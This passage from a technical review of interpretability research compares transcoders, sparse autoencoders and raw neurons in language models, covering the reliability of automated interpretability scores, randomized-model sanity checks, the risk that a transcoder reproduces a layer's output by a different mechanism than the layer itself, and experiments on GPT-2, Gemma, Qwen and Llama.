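A simpler explanation is that the blind rating used a small sample, which could easily have missed an advantage of 10 points. The two studies also used different measures. One was the share of features that a person found interpretable, and the other was the average accuracy of predictions. An automated comparison of transcoders with MLP-input SAEs would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of SAE.

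### How far the automated scores can be trusted

The scores agree moderately well with human judgment. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted about 700 passages. The human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. In *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way to train SAEs, three annotators did the same explaining and judging tasks as a model for 30 features. Their predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time, and their scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the model's.

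Automated interpretability scores vary little when the same SAE is scored repeatedly. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one SAE five times with different random seeds, using a standard benchmark's version of automated scoring. Two single scores had to differ by about 1.6 points for the difference to be reliable. Every gap between SAEs and transcoders in the table above is larger than that, although the scoring procedures differed. Chanin also found that, after accounting for differences between training runs, the score could not reliably separate close variants of one SAE design.

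Scores from different studies are harder to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in automated scores to choices in the scoring pipeline. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, point out that a score mixes the quality of the explanation with the interpretability of the feature, and they propose measures that need no explanation. Both problems are less serious when a comparison uses the same pipeline for SAEs and transcoders.

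More fundamentally, a high score may not show that a feature plays a role in the language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the fuzzing scores were similar to those for trained models, although a random model has learned nothing about language. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a token received a new random vector. SAEs can therefore get high scores because of regularities in the text that a random network preserves.

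Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized part of the SAE instead. They kept each decoder vector close to its random starting direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8) throughout training. On Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs scored 0.88, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Freezing the encoder at random values lowered scores much more, leaving only about 30% of features above 0.7. The researchers did not test transcoders and caution that the numbers may not carry over to them.

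Transcoder features are easier to describe than those of an MLP-output SAE, but given these findings, the scores do not show that they are closer to what the model computes. In the random-model experiment, Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero for a feature that fires on a single token. Features from random models tended to be concentrated on one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained models became less token-specific in later layers. Applying this measure to thousands of features from transcoders and MLP-input SAEs could show whether the blind rating's difference between 6 and 16 context-free features holds, without a human rater.

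## Tests against the network's own units

A transcoder can have readable features and barely raise the loss, yet compute the MLP layer's output differently from the layer itself. Dunefsky and colleagues found a sign of this in one of their blind case studies. A feature of their layer 8 transcoder for GPT-2 small fires on the word "caught", mainly when it is a participle. Its activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When the researchers replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the activations became 16.45 and 9.00, so the ratio between them fell from about 25 to less than two.

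The transcoders preserved the identity of the word but lost most of the information about its grammatical role. Such an error would barely change the average loss over millions of tokens, because the feature reached an activation of 11 on only 13 of the 12,800 prompts the researchers checked. The error was different for a second feature, which fires on semicolons in academic citations. With transcoders in the earlier layers, its activation fell from about 12 to about 5, but it still did not depend on whether a comma came before the year. Two features are too few to show how common either kind of error is, and both activations reflect the combined errors of eight transcoders.

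### Features and neurons on the "greater-than" task

Given the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small favors two-digit endings above 37. Earlier research had traced much of this behavior to MLP layer 10, so Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether transcoder features describe that layer more compactly than its neurons do. They measured performance on 100 prompts of this form, one for each two-digit starting year:

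probability difference = P(later years) − P(the starting year and earlier years)

The probabilities cover only the two-digit endings and sum to one. The researchers ranked features and neurons by how much their activations varied across the prompts, then set all but the top k to zero.

When fewer than 24 features or neurons were used, the features did better than the same number of neurons. A few features recovered most of the original model's performance, while matching them took many more neurons. The most variable features had a simple role, firing on years in a certain range and raising the probability of the years that follow.

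Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply. This feature raises the scores of all two-digit years about equally, which the researchers suggest may explain the drop. That explanation seems incomplete, because an exactly equal increase would cancel out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The researchers also show results without the feature, but they singled it out only after seeing the drop.

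The procedure probably favors the transcoder. Most of the transcoder's features are already at zero on any given token, whereas setting thousands of densely active neurons to zero also removes their average contribution to the output. Replacing each neuron's activation with its mean would have been a fairer test. Even if the transcoder did better on that test, the result would show only that a few features can reproduce the behavior, and they might compute it differently from the layer itself.

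### Matching outputs and matching mechanism

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this problem to sorting algorithms, which can return the same list by different steps. The concern applies more to transcoders than to SAEs. An SAE describes what a vector contains, so a poor choice of features makes the description awkward without misstating a computation. A transcoder replaces a computation, so if it uses a different mechanism, it may match the layer on ordinary text but diverge on unusual inputs.

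Olah's example is a function that returns the absolute value of every entry of its input. Two ReLU neurons per entry compute this exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a transcoder trained on the function learned this solution. Olah then made a single input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that fires on p and writes p, although the function does not treat p differently from any other input. The sparsity penalty favors this memorized solution because it uses only one active feature on p, instead of the three in the correct solution.

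Suppose the memorized feature has the activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and no other feature fires. On p, the activation is 1 and the output is correct. If the first entry of p falls to 0.9, the true output begins (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder's begins (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The change affects only the first of these entries in the true output, but all three in the transcoder's.

The Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output entry changes with each input entry, captures this difference. For the first three entries at p, the true Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorized feature's Jacobian has ones everywhere. When Olah penalized the difference between the two Jacobians, the memorized feature disappeared, though some other features remained slightly distorted.

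Olah describes these results as preliminary and notes that the problem is limited because an ordinary transcoder has to match the model after every MLP layer, which leaves little room for a different mechanism. Cross-layer transcoders have more room. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model of Boolean logic with known circuits, they can match the model's behavior while turning a multi-step circuit into a sum of one-step circuits.

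### A language model with known units

Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar test on natural language, using the sparse model described earlier. The model has five layers and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories generated by GPT-4. Each neuron in its MLP layers has a key vector, which determines when it fires, and a value vector, which it adds to the output. Exactly eight neurons fire on each token, so the output is a sum of eight scaled value vectors, and the researchers know which vectors they are. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Automated explanations of them had an accuracy of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for neurons in a dense model with the same loss.

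The researchers trained a transcoder and an MLP-output SAE on the middle layer and asked how well each had recovered the value vectors. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For each true value vector v_i, they found the most similar decoder vector d_j, then averaged over all N neurons:

recovery = (1/N) Σ_i max_j cos(v_i, d_j)

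The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465, while 8,192 random directions in the model's 256-dimensional space would score about 0.24. The SAE therefore recovered a good deal of the true structure, and the transcoder recovered much more but was still far from an exact match.

The ranking held, for reconstruction error as well as recovery, when the researchers changed the number of active features and the activation rule, with three training runs for each setting:

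| Setting | Recovery: transcoder | Recovery: SAE | Error: transcoder | Error: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 4 | 0.661 | 0.378 | 0.024 | 0.068 |
| TopK, K = 8 | 0.709 | 0.464 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| TopK, K = 16 | 0.720 | 0.469 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| BatchTopK, K = 8 | 0.701 | 0.411 | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| Matryoshka, K = 8 | 0.559 | 0.365 | 0.036 | 0.053 |

BatchTopK sets the number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of for each token. Matryoshka training requires smaller subsets of the dictionary to give usable reconstructions on their own.

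Korznikov and colleagues attribute the gap to the training objective. In their view, an SAE can reach low error with features that are geometrically convenient but play no part in the model, whereas a transcoder must reproduce the layer's behavior across many inputs. They add that the setting should suit SAEs, because every output is a sparse sum of fixed vectors. An SAE's decoder, they say, could in principle contain exactly those vectors.

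That last argument covers only the decoder. The SAE's encoder must infer which eight neurons fired from the output alone, using only one linear step and a TopK rule, whereas the transcoder starts from the neurons' own input. The SAE may therefore have done worse because of its weak encoder rather than its objective. Testing an SAE with a more powerful encoder would help separate the two explanations.

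The result is limited because the transcoder resembles the layer, which it could copy exactly at K = 8. The other settings remove the exact match, but the transcoder still has a linear encoder and decoder, and always has as many features as the layer has neurons. The researchers tested only one layer of a small model on a narrow range of text. Most importantly, they built the model to have sparse units, so the experiment cannot show that ordinary MLP layers contain such units.

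### Transcoder features that match neurons

Nobody knows the true units of an ordinary language model, but its neurons are an obvious candidate. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the same neuron. This is stricter than the recovery score above, which does not require one feature to match both a neuron's key and its value.

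Each neuron in the gated MLP layers of these models has two input vectors, w_up and w_gate. But when its activation is large, it responds to approximately one direction, which is w_up + w_gate for positive activations and w_up − w_gate for negative ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

In the later half of the layers, neuron features made up 48% to 59% of active features in eight of the 13 transcoders and 14% to 43% in the other five. They made up only 4% to 31% of all features in these dictionaries, but they fired much more often than the others. A large share of the features active in these transcoders on a typical token therefore gives much the same information as a list of the most active neurons.

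Some of these features clearly matter to the model. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a transcoder for that layer that write to the same part of the output. Of these, 63 have decoder vectors close to a neuron's. Removing the contributions of all 87 lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 lowered it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard those 24 as artifacts of incomplete training, but the difference between 75.2% and 30.6% suggests that they contribute when the other 63 are absent.

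### The remaining features

Shabalin and Piotrowski also used Jacobians to test whether transcoders respond to small changes in the input as the MLP layer does. Each active feature adds the product of its decoder and encoder vectors to the transcoder's Jacobian, so they could measure the contribution of any group of features. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the layer's. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. In the late layers of the six Gemma 3 transcoders they tested this way, an equal number of the most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the whole transcoder.

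This test gives neurons an advantage, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum of terms from its neurons. Olah also argues that a transcoder should not match the Jacobian perfectly. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other features, its Jacobian will contain one large component for that feature and nine small ones that are side effects of superposition. But a transcoder that has found the feature should still reproduce the large component, so superposition does not easily explain a score of 0.05. A stronger test would change activations substantially and compare the effects, which Shabalin and Piotrowski did not do.

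They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed. If a feature reflects something in the model, it should appear again in a second run. They counted a feature as recurring if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a feature in the other run. With TopK and about 32,000 features, 9,800 features recurred, of which 7,600 were neuron features. With about a million features, only 22,000 recurred, and just under half of those were neuron features. The layer has 20,480 neurons when each sign is counted separately.

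Training may explain part of this instability. In the TopK transcoders, many features that matched no neuron stayed close to their random starting directions, so they would differ between runs whatever the layer computes. With JumpReLU and about 262,000 features, however, 67,000 recurred and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurring features matched no single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for these features. Their broader conclusion that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the layer therefore goes further than their data.

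SAEs are also unstable. In a pair of TopK SAEs trained on MLP outputs, with about 262,000 features, 4.8% of features recurred, compared with about 8% in transcoders of the same size and sparsity. The transcoders were somewhat more stable on this one layer.

### KL divergence against reconstruction error

The comparison with neurons also depends on the measure of fidelity. Shabalin and Piotrowski used two. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares a layer's true output y with the approximation ŷ, where ȳ is the average output:

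FVU = mean of ‖y − ŷ‖² / mean of ‖y − ȳ‖²

It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for an approximation no better than the average. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead compares the predictions of the original model, P, with those of a replacement model, Q. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, uses the term "replacement model" for a language model in which more interpretable components stand in for the MLP layers. For each possible next token t:

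KL = Σ_t P(t) ln(P(t) / Q(t))

Unlike the spliced-in loss, KL divergence takes the whole distribution into account.

FVU and KL divergence can rank approximations in opposite orders. Suppose a layer's output has a variance of 100 in one direction, which has no effect on later layers, and 1 in another, which does affect them. An approximation that captures only the first direction has an FVU of about 0.01 but loses everything that affects the predictions. One that captures only the second has an FVU of about 0.99 but a KL divergence of zero.

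Keeping only the most active neurons in each layer gave poor results on both measures at first, and on Gemma 3 4B the FVU was above 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map to correct each layer's pruned output. Because the map is linear, it amounts to giving each neuron a new output vector, so the description stays as sparse as before. Across the models tested, the corrected neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but still had a substantially higher FVU. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behavior.

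The linear map was trained with a direct penalty on KL divergence, and the researchers report no matching step for the transcoders. A short period of similar training for the transcoders might reduce or reverse the neurons' lead on KL divergence.

In a footnote, Shabalin and Piotrowski write that earlier researchers preferred transcoders to MLP-output SAEs partly because transcoders had lower KL divergence at similar FVU. They give no figures, and the spliced-in losses on Gemma 2 2B favored the SAEs. They also suggest that MLP-output SAEs may be more promising for tracing circuits, but did not test this.

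### Neurons as a baseline

The two studies are compatible because they compare transcoders with different baselines. Korznikov and colleagues show that a transcoder can recover a layer's units better than an SAE when those units are sparse and known. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that the neurons themselves, which need little or no training, can rival a transcoder. Dunefsky and colleagues included neurons only in the greater-than task, so their main comparison could show that transcoders match SAEs but not that either improves on the neurons. The later results leave that question open for GPT-2 and Pythia, because Shabalin and Piotrowski did not examine these models, whose MLP layers are not gated.

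Transcoders capture some things that neurons miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect common two-word phrases such as "social security". For each of 1,500 phrases, they chose the feature or neuron that best separated text containing the phrase from similar text without it, then checked whether the phrase appeared in the example that activated that feature or neuron most strongly. On Gemma 3 4B, it appeared for 75.6% of the phrases with transcoder features and for none with neurons. But the advantage depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained. On Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a transcoder with Matryoshka training, 2.6% for one with ordinary TopK training and 0.6% for neurons.
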